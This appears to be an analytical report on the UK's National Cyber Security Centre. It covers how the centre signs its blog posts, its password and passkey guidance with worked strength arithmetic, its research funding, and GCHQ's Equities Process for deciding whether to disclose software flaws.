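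The NCSC's leaders seem to have become more formal in public since Levy left. Part of the difference comes from the occasion, since a chief executive addressing company directors would not sound like an engineer saying goodbye on a blog. The leaders still criticise the technology industry, and arguably ask more of government than before, but jokes and confessions are harder to find.

### A first name and an initial

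Hannigan wrote in 2019 that the NCSC hid the identities of most of its blog authors to protect them. It still withholds most surnames. Flo D, for example, wrote the December 2026 post on cryptography, and Paul J and Brad A signed a post that October about a new AI chapter in the centre's book of research problems. The Record reported in *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* that the centre does not disclose most staff's surnames because it is part of GCHQ.

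Some senior staff publish without their surnames. Whitehouse's co-author in 2025 appeared only as Paul W, although he was the centre's principal technical director. The caution makes sense in an agency whose staff may move between public and secret work. A foreign intelligence service could use a full name to find someone's home, family or former colleagues, and a well-known specialist might no longer be able to take a secret post.

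But an initial makes it harder for readers to judge an author's expertise. A reader deciding whether to believe David C's claim that prompt injection may never have a complete fix can follow his links, test his reasoning against published research and see that he discussed the subject with an outside expert. They can also compare the claim with his 2023 post, which carries the same job title, NCSC Technical Director for Platforms Research. But they cannot look up his academic papers, his previous employers or his record in other debates. They also cannot find out whether he has ever worked on GCHQ's intelligence side, which some readers would want to know before taking its security advice.

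Not knowing who wrote this post matters little, because the argument is all on the page and a competent reader can check it. It would matter much more if he had asked readers to accept a conclusion based on secret evidence. The NCSC tends to attach a full name to such claims, as when Horne gave the share of attacks that came from states. This approach is sensible, though it helps specialists more than other readers. A small business owner can't check the reasoning about language models and has to rely on the job title and the NCSC's name.

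Partial anonymity also disadvantages the writers. Security researchers build their reputations by publishing under a name that others recognise, and someone known as David C cannot easily take that credit to a conference or a new employer. Journalists may also attribute the work to the institution. The Record's article gave his name and job title, but its headline attributed his warning to "UK intelligence", which makes one engineer's carefully qualified argument sound like a spy agency's finding.

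### Reliance on a few people

In 2019 Hannigan worried that the NCSC relied too heavily on a few technical experts, by which he meant the specialists on its management board and their immediate teams. He was writing about skills, but the way the centre signs what it publishes has a similar effect on its public reputation. If readers know only a few staff by name, they place their trust in those people, who can leave. Levy was the most obvious case. He devised the centre's best-known services and explained to outsiders how it checked its advice, but he also co-wrote GCHQ's controversial proposals on encrypted messages. His credibility therefore supported the agency's intelligence interests as well as its public advice, and when he resigned, his successor had to build his own credibility.

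The chief executive's job has been easier to hand over. The centre has had three permanent chief executives and an interim one in ten years, and has published annual reviews and answered for its work in public throughout. It is less clear whether the technical side has become less dependent on a few people since 2019. Posts by Flo D, David C and others suggest that it has more than one capable writer, but readers cannot tell from first names and initials how many experts there are or how many have recently left.

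Attaching a reputation to a job can help it last. A weekly Substack newsletter goes out under Whitehouse's job title, CTO at NCSC. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (CTO at NCSC, 2025) collected links on subjects including new Chinese quantum and optical computing hardware and a Chinese platform where more than 153,000 registered security researchers report software flaws. A future chief technology officer could take over the title and its readers, although those who came for one person's judgement might leave.

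### GCHQ's director takes the stage

GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, has also begun to speak in public more regularly. In May 2026 its director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave the first GCHQ annual lecture at Bletchley Park. The date marked the 80th anniversary of the agreement that grew into the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. She said it was "rare for any head of an intelligence agency to speak in public", the IET, a professional body for engineers, reported. She said she was doing so because Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" in which to stay ahead of increasingly brazen adversaries.

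Her predecessors also spoke in public. Hannigan gave several speeches as director, though he describes the GCHQ of that period as even less public than MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service. The promise of an annual lecture is new. Without that promise, a director could stay silent after a scandal and no one would notice, but people would notice a cancelled annual lecture. She still chooses the topic, and could give the lecture every year without mentioning a disagreement between GCHQ's two missions.

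The lecture also introduced a blueprint for a national cyber defence capability, which is the NCSC's subject. Horne reports to Keast-Butler, so she can naturally speak about it. But the NCSC gained its own leaders and London office partly so that companies would feel comfortable dealing with it. The more often GCHQ's director presents the country's cyber defences herself, the harder it may be for wary companies to see the NCSC as distinct from GCHQ.

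## How does the NCSC write its technical guidance, and how can outsiders challenge it?

Readers cannot look up David C's career, but they can judge his advice if the NCSC publishes enough of the thinking behind it. Ian Levy claimed that the centre publishes the rationale for its guidance and most of the evidence. The password advice is a good test of this claim because other specialists have attacked the advice, and part of the argument for it is arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

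### From a problem to a page

Guidance starts with something that people find hard to do securely. An NCSC research team, the Sociotechnical Security Group, studies how people behave around technology and feeds the results into the centre's advice. In *The Sociotechnical Security Group Problem Book*, the team argues that "a system cannot be secure, unless it is usable". By that reasoning, a password rule is flawed if most people cannot follow it.

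The NCSC labels its web pages for particular readers, from families and sole traders to security professionals, and it sometimes gives the same advice in two versions. On 6 August 2021 Kate R, who led the people team in the Sociotechnical Security Group, explained in *The logic behind three random words* why the centre tells people to make passwords out of three random words. She was writing for large organisations and security professionals. The NCSC issued a shorter press release the same day and addressed it to families and small firms as well.

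Kate R wrote that these passwords were "strong enough for many purposes", and admitted that how they compare with complex passwords depends on assumptions about users' behaviour. The shorter press release leaves out both qualifications. Its summary reports experts arguing that the method is more secure than the traditional advice, which Levy called "simply daft". The centre could have kept some of the caution in plain language, since anyone can understand "for many purposes", but it probably wanted a simple message for its campaign.

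Before publication, a draft goes through a technical quality check that outsiders cannot see. Kate R's page lists her job title, the date and the intended readers, but not the reviewers or what they changed. Freedom of information law does not cover the NCSC, so outsiders cannot demand the drafts or the comments on them and can test only the finished argument.

Outsiders cannot fully test some NCSC publications. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and readers cannot tell how much of a judgement rests on the classified part. Levy's phrase "most of the evidence" allows for such cases. Password advice is different, because the evidence that people choose bad passwords does not depend on secret intelligence.

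### Why three random words?

For years, websites and employers required passwords to contain capitals, numbers and symbols. Kate R explains why this backfires. Most people cannot remember random strings of characters, so they alter a familiar word in predictable ways, such as replacing "o" with a zero or adding an exclamation mark. Attackers know these habits and set their guessing software to try them early, so a password like "Pa55word!" is easy to guess even though it may satisfy a website's rules.

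The same reasoning supports the NCSC's advice against making staff change their passwords regularly. Kate R observes that people who have to invent another password use variations of one they already have. An employee whose "Autumn2026!" expires may well choose "Winter2027!", which an attacker who has stolen the old password could guess. A forced change does lock out a thief who has not yet used a stolen password and doesn't think to try variations. But this benefit is small for the trouble that forced changes cause, and an organisation can get most of it by changing passwords when it suspects a theft.

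The NCSC advises people to make passwords from three random words, such as "kettleviolingravel". Kate R gives four reasons for the method. Several words make a longer password than one. The method's name contains the whole instruction, so the NCSC can explain it quickly on a poster or the radio. The method steers people away from the usual single word with a few characters substituted. And people can remember the password and type it correctly. Much of this case is about whether people will follow the advice, which a purely mathematical comparison would miss.

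### How strong are they?

If a computer picks three words at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or 10¹², possible passwords. Picking eight characters at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard gives 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, which is more than 6,000 times as many.

How long a password lasts depends on where the attacker makes guesses. A website can slow down someone who types guesses into its login page, perhaps to 100 an hour. A thief who has stolen the site's password database faces no such limit. Sites normally store each password in a scrambled form called a hash, and the thief scrambles one guess after another until the result matches a stored hash. If the site used a fast scrambling method, the thief might manage 10 billion guesses a second. The table shows how long trying every possible password would take. On average, an attacker would succeed in half that time.

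| Password | Possibilities | At 10 billion guesses a second | At 100 guesses an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words from a list of 1,000 | 10⁹ | 0.1 seconds | about 1,100 years |
| Three words from a list of 10,000 | 10¹² | 100 seconds | about 1.1 million years |
| Eight characters from 95 | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | about 7.7 days | about 7.6 billion years |
| Four words from a list of 10,000 | 10¹⁶ | about 11.6 days | about 11 billion years |

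Three random words are more than enough for a website that limits guesses, so the extra strength of eight random characters is unnecessary there. If a thief has stolen a database of passwords protected by fast hashes, the words last less than two minutes and the characters about a week. A fourth word would make the password stronger than the eight characters. The website's owner can do more than the user. If the site used a deliberately slow hash that held the thief to 10,000 guesses a second, three words would last about three years.

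All these times are upper limits, because people don't choose words at random but think of pets, colours and football teams. If most of them pick from 1,000 favourite words, their passwords belong in the top row of the table. People don't choose eight characters at random either, so a password like "Pa55word!" is far weaker than the third row suggests. A fair comparison has to use the passwords people actually create under each rule, and those can't be worked out by arithmetic alone.

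### The objections

Kate R replied to several concerns that organisations had raised with the NCSC, including that attackers have software designed to guess three-word passwords. She agreed, but pointed out that they also have software for guessing complex ones. A thief with a large database does not know which method each user followed, so they have to run several programs, which takes longer than running one. She called the goal "password diversity".

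Her argument holds for large thefts. If the site has scrambled each password differently, as it should, a thief with a million accounts would need up to 100 extra seconds for each, or about three years in total on the same equipment. A thief who wants one particular person's account needs only the 100 extra seconds. The argument also weakens as more people take the advice, because attackers would then try three words first. Kate R acknowledged this and hoped that the industry would rely less on passwords before the problem became serious.

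Another concern was that people would choose three-word passwords that already appear on lists of common ones. She replied that complexity rules let through plenty of common passwords too, and recommended that sites set a minimum length and ban known weak passwords. She also accepted that nobody can remember a separate set of three words for every account, so she advised people to store their passwords in a browser, in a password manager (a program that creates and remembers them) or on paper. The benefit of strong, unique passwords outweighs the small risk that someone finds the paper.

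Critics ask why the NCSC recommends three words at all. In ITPro's *Skip the three words thing*, a columnist who otherwise admired the centre's work argued that it should simply tell people to use a password manager. The advice on three words, he wrote, "was wrong then and remains so to this day". Kate R acknowledged in her post that the random passwords a manager creates are stronger than three words, but she did not think the comparison useful while so few people used managers.

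The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how people respond to advice. The critics would be right if a blunt instruction persuaded most people to install a password manager, but if most people ignored it and kept using passwords like "Pa55word!", the NCSC's second-best method would protect more of them. Kate R doesn't say how many people used managers or how many would start if told to, so readers cannot settle the question from her post.

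Her post only partly lives up to Levy's claim. She explains the rationale clearly and addresses the objections, which is more than most official advice does. But the post appeared nearly five years after the advice, and the NCSC said in its press release that its experts were explaining the logic in depth "for the first time". She links to other NCSC pages but to no independent research. She mentions "many attempts" to measure which passwords are easier to guess, but names none and gives no estimate of password strength. The press release includes support from the consumer group Which?, though the group's policy director praised strong, memorable passwords in general and did not mention three random words.

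### The move to passkeys

The NCSC did better when it changed its advice about logging in. In January 2025, Whitehouse, David C and James L wrote in *Passkeys* that they wanted passkeys to replace passwords but could not yet recommend them for everyone.

A passkey uses public-key cryptography, an idea GCHQ once kept secret. The user's device creates a pair of matching keys for each website. The website gets the public key, which is useless to a thief. The user keeps the private key on the device or in a credential manager, a program that can copy it to their other devices. To log in, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses the private key to answer a challenge from the website. The user never types a secret into the website, so nobody can trick them into typing it on a fake one. Each site has its own pair of keys, so a break-in at one doesn't put the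 user's other accounts at risk. Whitehouse and his co-authors cited Microsoft's finding that its users took 8 seconds on average to log in with a passkey and 69 seconds with a password and a second check.

The post then listed the obstacles at length. Users did not know what would happen if they lost their phone. Moving passkeys between different companies' credential managers was difficult. Attackers who could not steal a passkey would probably target account recovery instead. Some people share a phone with their family or use the internet at a library, and have no private place to keep a passkey. Websites also disagreed about whether a passkey counted as one form of proof or two. The post still told any individual who had read that far to "almost definitely" use passkeys. The NCSC was holding back a recommendation to the whole country, which includes many people who would never read a technical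 blog.

The centre changed its position 15 months later, on 23 April 2026. NCSC's *Leave passwords in the past* said that passkeys should now be consumers' first choice for every digital service. For services that do not support them, it recommended a password with two-step verification, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The centre published a technical paper alongside the announcement.

The NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) explains how its researchers compared very different login methods on the same terms. They divided the life of each method into stages: creating it, storing it, using it and, where necessary, copying, cancelling or recovering it. For each stage, they asked which common attacks could succeed and what an attacker would need.

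The researchers concluded that attackers can phish every traditional form of two-step verification. If someone enters a password and a text-message code on a fake website, the attacker can pass both to the real one within seconds. They found passkeys at least as secure as these traditional methods against all the common attacks they considered. The NCSC also concluded that a passkey login counts as multi-factor if the website requires the device to check who is using it.

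SC Media UK (2026) reported that the NCSC now thought the industry had made enough progress. Because the NCSC had made its doubts public in 2025, readers can compare the two positions and see much of what changed. Outsiders can also challenge the security argument, because the technical standards behind passkeys are public and a researcher can point to an attack that the NCSC overlooked.

It is harder to trace how the NCSC dealt with the practical obstacles. Its 2026 explanation covers security from an individual user's point of view and does not return to families who share a phone or people who rely on a library. The NCSC credits extensive discussions with websites, technology companies and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys. These organisations were the obvious ones to consult about how well passkeys work, but they also wanted the NCSC to endorse passkeys.

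The technical paper acknowledged the remaining dangers. A passage quoted in Authsignal's *The UK's NCSC made the strongest official case for passkeys* predicts that attackers who break into an account by other means will increasingly register their own passkeys so they can get back in later. Authsignal, which sells login technology, added that most products do not make it easy for users to find and remove such passkeys.

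### Is the guidance too vague?

Much of the NCSC's guidance for organisations describes the result they should achieve and leaves the method to them, unlike "Use three random words", which tells people exactly what to do. For example, the NCSC might tell an organisation to understand its most important risks but not give it a form to fill in or a score to reach. Some readers complain that they cannot act on such advice.

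*Overview, Summary, Thoughts, and Recommendations on the NCSC Cyber Security Risk Management*, a commentary on a personal website, asks for a flowchart or roadmap that connects the centre's tools into one process from start to finish. It also says the guidance has too little on how to adapt to new technologies such as AI, or on what to do when staff resist change. One commentary doesn't show how widespread these complaints are, but a small organisation without a risk specialist would understandably want more direction.

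The NCSC chose this approach after its predecessor, CESG, had promoted a single method of managing cyber risk across government. In October 2017 the NCSC announced that it would offer a "toolbox" of methods instead. Silicon UK's *NCSC To Revamp Cyber Risk Management Guidance* quoted the NCSC's lead researcher on risk, John Y, as saying that requiring particular techniques across the whole public sector "can have unintended consequences". A hospital and a tax office face different dangers, and staff who must follow one method may complete the paperwork without thinking about the dangers their own organisation faces.

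The NCSC accepts part of this criticism. Its Sociotechnical Security Group shares the worry about "blind compliance", but the group's problem book says that practitioners need "clear and authoritative guidance" and that the NCSC has to balance a variety of approaches against some consistency across the profession.

Vague guidance is also harder to prove wrong. If an organisation follows general advice and still suffers an attack, the NCSC can reply that the organisation applied the advice badly. By contrast, anyone with a calculator can test the claim about three random words, and a critic can say exactly where they disagree. Critics can most easily challenge the centre's most specific advice, and they can do the most to improve it.

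### How researchers get involved

Anyone can write to the NCSC. Whitehouse and his co-authors ended their post on passkeys by asking for feedback and questions, and researchers can also report security flaws. Academics have another route because the NCSC helps fund research on the problems its guidance has to address.

The NCSC supports four research institutes together with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university science. RISCS studies the human and social side of security, RITICS covers the computers that control physical systems such as power grids, RISE covers secure hardware, and VeTSS studies ways to prove mathematically that software does what its designers intended. NCSC's *Research and academia* calls them "virtual" institutes because their members work at different universities. Some of this work predates the NCSC. According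 to Imperial College London, RITICS began in 2014 and relaunched with NCSC funding in 2018.

The funding is modest but useful. University of Cambridge (2017) put the budget for RISE at £5 million over five years. VeTSS later reported on a £7.5 million call for projects that fitted the four institutes' work. One winning team, from Newcastle and Liverpool, worked with Google on secure software development, and another, from Glasgow and Leeds, worked with Meta on how programs manage memory.

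The NCSC also publishes the questions it wants researchers to answer. It introduced its research problem book in 2020 and has since added chapters, including one on hardware. The Sociotechnical Security Group's book has nine problems, such as how to explain cyber risk to company directors and how to help people stay secure in their daily lives. The group explains why the NCSC needs an answer to each one. It invites ideas from current and future partners in universities, industry and government, and gives Helen L.'s email address as the contact.

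The group had already raised AI in that book, asking under the heading of managing uncertainty how people could trust intelligent systems that reach decisions by their own processes. In October 2026 the NCSC gave AI a chapter in its main research problem book. Paul J and Brad A introduced the chapter by arguing that the newest AI systems were changing what both attackers and defenders could do. A problem book suits a fast-moving subject like AI because the centre can admit what it does not know without giving advice that may soon be out of date.

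The research institutes have written their own lists of problems. Dongol and Raad (2024) describe *VeTSS Problem Book 2024* as a living document written by the research community for itself. Its questions include how to specify what an AI model guarantees and how to verify AI components in systems that have to survive attacks. Researchers can cite the book when they apply for funding, and they can email corrections. The two directors handle small changes and take larger ones to an advisory board. Dongol and Raad say the book is incomplete and warn against using it as a long-term test of which research matters. RISCS's *Problem Page* also lists problems that its community and partners have proposed.

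Dongol and Raad describe the NCSC's own problem book differently, as a high-level tool for discussion "within the organisation". If they are right, outsiders can learn from the book what the centre is interested in, but they have less influence over the list than VeTSS members do.

The NCSC also helps to fund the institutes, and NCSC (2023) announced the appointment of Dongol and Raad as directors of VeTSS. An academic who hopes for another grant might hesitate to criticise the centre's advice. EPSRC's share of the funding and the researchers' university posts give them some protection, and a study that showed a flaw in official guidance could build its author's reputation.

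Outsiders therefore have several ways to put an argument to the NCSC, but they cannot make it reply. The centre does not have to publish the criticism it receives or give reasons for rejecting it. Kate R answered critics and kept the advice, while the centre changed its position on passkeys after progress in the industry and its own research. Neither case shows an outside critic persuading the NCSC that it had been wrong. The centre can also remove a page, as it did with some of its advice on encryption.

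## What does the NCSC disclose about security flaws?

When GCHQ's staff find a flaw in a company's software and tell nobody, outsiders see no sign of it. This makes withheld flaws harder to detect than deleted advice, because someone has usually saved a copy of any page the NCSC removes.

Disclosing a flaw starts with telling the company that makes the product, so that it can write a fix, or patch. The public normally hears about the flaw only when the patch comes out. How much the NCSC reveals depends on who found the flaw. For flaws that GCHQ finds, the NCSC has published the procedure for deciding whether to disclose them, but almost none of the decisions. It promises to pass on any flaw that outsiders report to it. For several years, its chief executive also chaired a board that published detailed criticism of the Chinese supplier Huawei.

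### How GCHQ decides

GCHQ and the NCSC first publicly described the Equities Process in November 2018, a year after the US government published its own version, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. In its announcement, the NCSC said that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find".

GCHQ calls a flaw it knows about an "equity". Analysts at GCHQ or elsewhere in government may find one in their work, and GCHQ runs the process for handling these flaws on behalf of the whole government. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects that process, and its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* names the three bodies involved.

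The Equities Technical Panel consists of specialists from across the intelligence agencies and, according to the previous year's IPCO report, from the Ministry of Defence. The Equity Board sits above the panel and brings in other departments "as required". A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board and answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive chairs the Equities Oversight Committee, which checks that the process is working and can take cases the board refers to it.

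Accounts of the chief executive's role in the last stage differ slightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* said that the chief executive reviews a decision not to disclose as the final check. IPCO's description suggests that the chief executive's committee supervises the system and rules only on cases that the board escalates. If this is right, the board settles most cases, and the chief executive may never have considered a given flaw that GCHQ keeps secret. According to GCHQ's published description, the chief executive can also refer a decision to GCHQ's director and then to the Foreign Secretary in exceptional cases.

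Suppose an analyst finds a flaw in a router that both British offices and a hostile government's ministries use. The people deciding whether to disclose it have to consider three things. The first is the remedy, meaning whether the manufacturer could fix the flaw and whether the NCSC could protect British users in some other way. The second is the operational need, meaning what intelligence the flaw would provide and whether GCHQ could get it by other means. The third is the defensive risk, which depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it.

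They start from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. Under the test in IPCO's *The Equities Process*, keeping a flaw secret requires "a clear and overriding national security benefit". In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Levy gave a second possible reason for secrecy, which is that disclosure might make the product's users less secure. If the manufacturer needed a year to redesign the router, for example, news of the flaw could leak to criminals long before anyone could install a patch. GCHQ may therefore keep quiet about a flaw that it has no plans to use. Within twelve months of each decision to keep a flaw secret, it reviews that decision.

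GCHQ says the process exempts flaws that an ally has already considered under a similar procedure, flaws in products that the maker no longer supports, and weaknesses in products that are insecure by design. The last two are exempt because nobody is likely to produce a patch. The exemption for allies is harder to defend. If the US National Security Agency finds a flaw, decides to keep it secret and shares it with GCHQ, American officials will have weighed its intelligence value against the danger to American networks, but no British panel need have considered the risk to British users such as hospitals. The two agencies work closely together, so many flaws could be exempt for this reason, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

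### What the Commissioner checks

GCHQ's director invited the Commissioner to oversee the process in 2018. Inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched a meeting of the Equity Board. They saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO asked how far GCHQ was assessing "the aggregate risk of these decisions over time".

An example with invented figures shows why that is a good question. Suppose someone else has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw within a year. GCHQ might reasonably accept that risk for one valuable flaw. But if it holds 30 of them, and the chances are independent, the probability that someone else finds at least one within a year is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A board that judges each flaw separately could therefore make 30 reasonable decisions that together expose the country to more risk than the board would have accepted.

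The inspectors also told GCHQ that it should refer explicitly to the NCSC's relevant assessments of cyber risk in its decisions, and they wanted better oversight by ministers. The Foreign Secretary has a legal duty to consider the public interest in secure telecommunications, and cannot do so without knowing how the retained flaws might affect that security. GCHQ was due to start sending the Foreign Secretary an annual report on the process.

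The Commissioner's oversight became a legal duty in December 2022. Until then it had depended on the director's invitation, which a later director could have withdrawn. In a separate dispute in July 2024, the Foreign Secretary refused to show the Commissioner some documents about overseas operations, the first time any public authority had refused him a document. He formally demanded them under his legal powers to compel disclosure, and a new Foreign Secretary handed them over that September.

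IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022* contains the fullest recent findings. After an inspection that January, the Commissioner's staff concluded that the process was "working effectively". They found that GCHQ was making reasoned decisions, supporting them with appropriate evidence and recording them in enough detail, and that the Oversight Committee was getting fuller written updates before its meetings. But they also noted that the process was relevant to the operations of other public authorities, and asked how GCHQ made sure it considered flaws that those authorities discovered or acquired. Omitting those flaws could leave a significant gap, because police forces also hack into suspects' devices. IPCO promised to report on progress the following year.

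Since then the public has learned much less. The key points in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) do not include the Equities Process. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists it among the duties the Commissioner has taken on without extra money, but gives no findings about it. In that report, IPCO dropped its separate chapters on each agency, which had made earlier reports long and repetitive, and covered only the themes it thought most significant.

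The change of format probably explains the omission. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, also told the Prime Minister that, unlike in previous years, he had not needed to write separately about matters too sensitive to publish, so there is no particular reason to suspect that he made a damaging finding in 2024 and kept it secret. But readers cannot tell whether his inspectors examined the process closely that year and were satisfied, or gave it little time. His budget for 2025/26 was about 4% lower than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough.

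### What stays secret

GCHQ does not publish how many flaws it keeps secret, what share of its discoveries they represent, how long it keeps them or which products they affect. The US government has released one figure, the 39 flaws it disclosed to manufacturers or the public in 2023, but did not say how many it had kept. Publishing a British total would reveal little that an adversary could use. An adversary who learned that GCHQ held 40 flaws would not know which of their own computers were vulnerable, but the public could see whether the number was rising.

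In one case Parliament did publish a passage about a particular decision, but it explains almost nothing. GCHQ wrote to the Intelligence and Security Committee in late 2022 about an investigation. The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* reproduces the passage, in which asterisks replace the cause, the effect and the action that GCHQ took. Readers can see only that "as per its equities process, it had no option" but to do something about an unacceptable cyber security risk.

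The committee added that the affair raised concerns about GCHQ's recruitment and vetting. GCHQ may have had to give up a flaw, or a tool that relied on one, because an insider had put it at risk. That is a guess, and GCHQ refused to comment on the missing words. The case suggests that the process can sometimes force GCHQ to act against its wishes, but readers have only GCHQ's account, with the most important words missing.

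### Would a separate NCSC do better?

Levy expected people to say that the government should disclose every flaw, and called the idea "naïve". He also denied that the problem had much to do with the NCSC being part of GCHQ. He argued that if the NCSC were separate, the rest of the intelligence community would still search for flaws, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or influence what happened to them, so the country would probably be less secure.

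He was surely right that moving the NCSC would not stop GCHQ from looking for ways into foreign networks, but a separate NCSC might not have to lose its say. Parliament could require the agencies to bring every flaw to a board on which an independent NCSC had a seat. In the American process, the Department of Homeland Security, which is not part of the National Security Agency, sits on the deciding board alongside the Treasury and the Department of Commerce.

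A seat on a board might still be less useful than working in the same agency. When the intelligence side says that nobody else could find a flaw, only someone with the right clearance and a detailed understanding of the attack can contradict it. Staff who have worked on both missions are more likely to know what to ask, and to hear about a flaw before its finders have grown attached to it. Levy's argument is strongest on this practical point. But only insiders can observe the advantage he described, and no public record shows how often the NCSC argues for disclosure and loses.

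The objection to his argument is that GCHQ both runs the process and benefits when a flaw stays secret. The NCSC chairs the two senior bodies, which gives the defensive side more weight than critics sometimes acknowledge. However, the NCSC's chief executive answers to GCHQ's director and, through the director, to the Foreign Secretary, who receives GCHQ's intelligence and authorises many of its operations. The director and the Foreign Secretary both have to consider more than the interests of the people who use the flawed product.

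In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication but complained that the people deciding "seem to come almost exclusively from the British intelligence community". The published process did not name the other departments that might attend the Equity Board. The companies have their own reasons to want disclosure, since customers blame them when someone exploits a flaw in their products, but on this question their interests are mostly the same as their customers'.

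Levy made a good case for including the NCSC's specialists in decisions about disclosing flaws, but a much weaker one for letting the intelligence agencies supply nearly everyone else. The government could give the health and business departments permanent seats without moving the NCSC out of GCHQ. Their representatives would need security clearance and technical help, and the risk of leaks would rise slightly, but these drawbacks seem modest.

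### What BlueKeep can prove

In May 2019 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows and credited the NCSC with reporting it. The flaw, which became known as BlueKeep, was in the feature that lets people control a computer remotely. An attacker could take complete control of a machine without a password. The flaw did not affect Windows 8 or 10, but Microsoft thought it dangerous enough to write patches for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which it had stopped supporting.

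In *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, the American computer security researcher Weaver (2019) set out three ways the NCSC might have come to report the flaw. GCHQ could have found it and simply told Microsoft. It could have found the flaw and used it against targets, then disclosed it after learning that an adversary had found it too. Or it could have caught an adversary using the flaw. Weaver thought each explanation would reflect well on GCHQ. He asked the agency to reveal which was true, since adversaries would learn nothing new from the answer.

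The three versions support very different conclusions about the Equities Process. In the first, GCHQ gave up a tool that any intelligence agency would value, which would be strong evidence that it does disclose flaws by default. In the second, it left everyone with an affected machine exposed for as long as the flaw was useful. Weaver considered that responsible, and wrote that he would probably do the same if he ran GCHQ. A hospital manager with old Windows computers might disagree, because a similar decision by the NSA contributed to the disruption of the NHS. The NSA had kept a Windows flaw secret and warned Microsoft once it knew that outsiders had EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch before the tool became public, but many organisations had still not installed it two months later, when WannaCry used the same flaw to disrupt the NHS. The third version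 would show that GCHQ is good at detecting attacks, but would reveal little about what it does with the flaws it finds itself.

Another possibility, which Weaver didn't discuss, is that an outside researcher reported the flaw to the NCSC. The NCSC promises to disclose anything it receives that way, so in that case the Equities Process would have played no part.

GCHQ does not appear to have answered him. BlueKeep shows that GCHQ has disclosed at least one powerful flaw, but not how often it does so, because the public sees only the flaws that it discloses. The case also casts some doubt on the exemption for unsupported products. GCHQ assumes that nobody will fix them, but Microsoft fixed two of them because the danger was so great.

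### Has AI changed the process?

The NCSC's leaders spent much of 2026 warning that AI tools would soon expose large numbers of hidden flaws. If they are right, judgements in the Equities Process ought to change, because the case for keeping a flaw secret depends partly on nobody else finding it.

If AI raised the yearly chance of rediscovery from the invented 5% used earlier to 50%, the monthly chance would rise from about 0.4% to nearly 6%. A review within twelve months is reasonable at the lower rate. At the higher rate, there is an even chance that someone else will find the flaw before a review held at twelve months. GCHQ could respond by reviewing its decisions every month or by keeping far fewer flaws secret.

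Other effects of AI point the opposite way. As manufacturers patch more flaws, GCHQ loses ways into its targets' systems, so its intelligence staff may value the remaining ones more. A manufacturer already handling thousands of reports may take longer to fix another flaw. And if GCHQ's own tools find flaws faster, the technical panel may not have time to examine each one as carefully as inspectors found it did in 2022.

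There is no public sign that GCHQ has changed the criteria, the membership of the three bodies or the timing of reviews, though it may have done so privately. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has started to examine how agencies use AI, but it describes its interest mainly in terms of privacy. IPCO lists tools that help staff apply for surveillance powers, carry out authorised activity, and analyse and manage the data they obtain, but it doesn't mention tools that search software for flaws.

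IPCO's public reports also lag well behind the technology. In August 2026, the newest report listed in its *Annual Reports* was from December 2025 and covered 2024. The inspectors' old question about other public authorities has become more important, because a police force or department with few specialists might now use an AI tool to find serious flaws.

### Flaws that outsiders report

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a government website may not know who to tell, and may worry that the owner will call the police. In 2018 the NCSC opened a service to take such reports and pass them to whoever runs the system. It worked with HackerOne, a company that handles flaw reports for many organisations.

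Researchers also had a reason to be wary of reporting flaws to the NCSC, since they might be giving GCHQ a new way to hack people. To address this, the NCSC promised that anything outsiders reported was "exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed". The journalist Kevin Townsend, who quoted the promise in SecurityWeek, wrote that HackerOne's role ensured that the NCSC would keep it. HackerOne is an outside company that knows about each report, so the NCSC cannot easily deny receiving it.

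This commitment is much clearer than GCHQ's default of disclosing the flaws it finds itself, because it makes no exception for intelligence needs. GCHQ usually gives up little by keeping it, since the service deals mainly with British government websites, which GCHQ has no obvious wish to break into. The promise would be harder to keep if someone reported a flaw in a phone that foreign officials carry. Even then, the NCSC would have to tell the manufacturer, but the promise as quoted does not prevent GCHQ's intelligence staff from learning about the flaw before the patch is ready.

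The NCSC also wants other organisations to receive vulnerability reports themselves. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* is for organisations of any size that want to set up a process for this, and includes a basic policy they can adapt. It also has response plans for two common problems. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in its visitors' browsers. In a subdomain takeover, an organisation stops using part of its web address but leaves it pointing to an outside hosting service, where a stranger can claim it and publish a convincing fake page.

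### The contact-tracing app

In May 2020 the NCSC opened some of its own advice to the same kind of scrutiny. The NHS was about to test a Covid-19 contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight, and the NCSC had advised on the app's security. Levy published a blog post and a technical paper explaining the design, and the developers released the source code a few days later.

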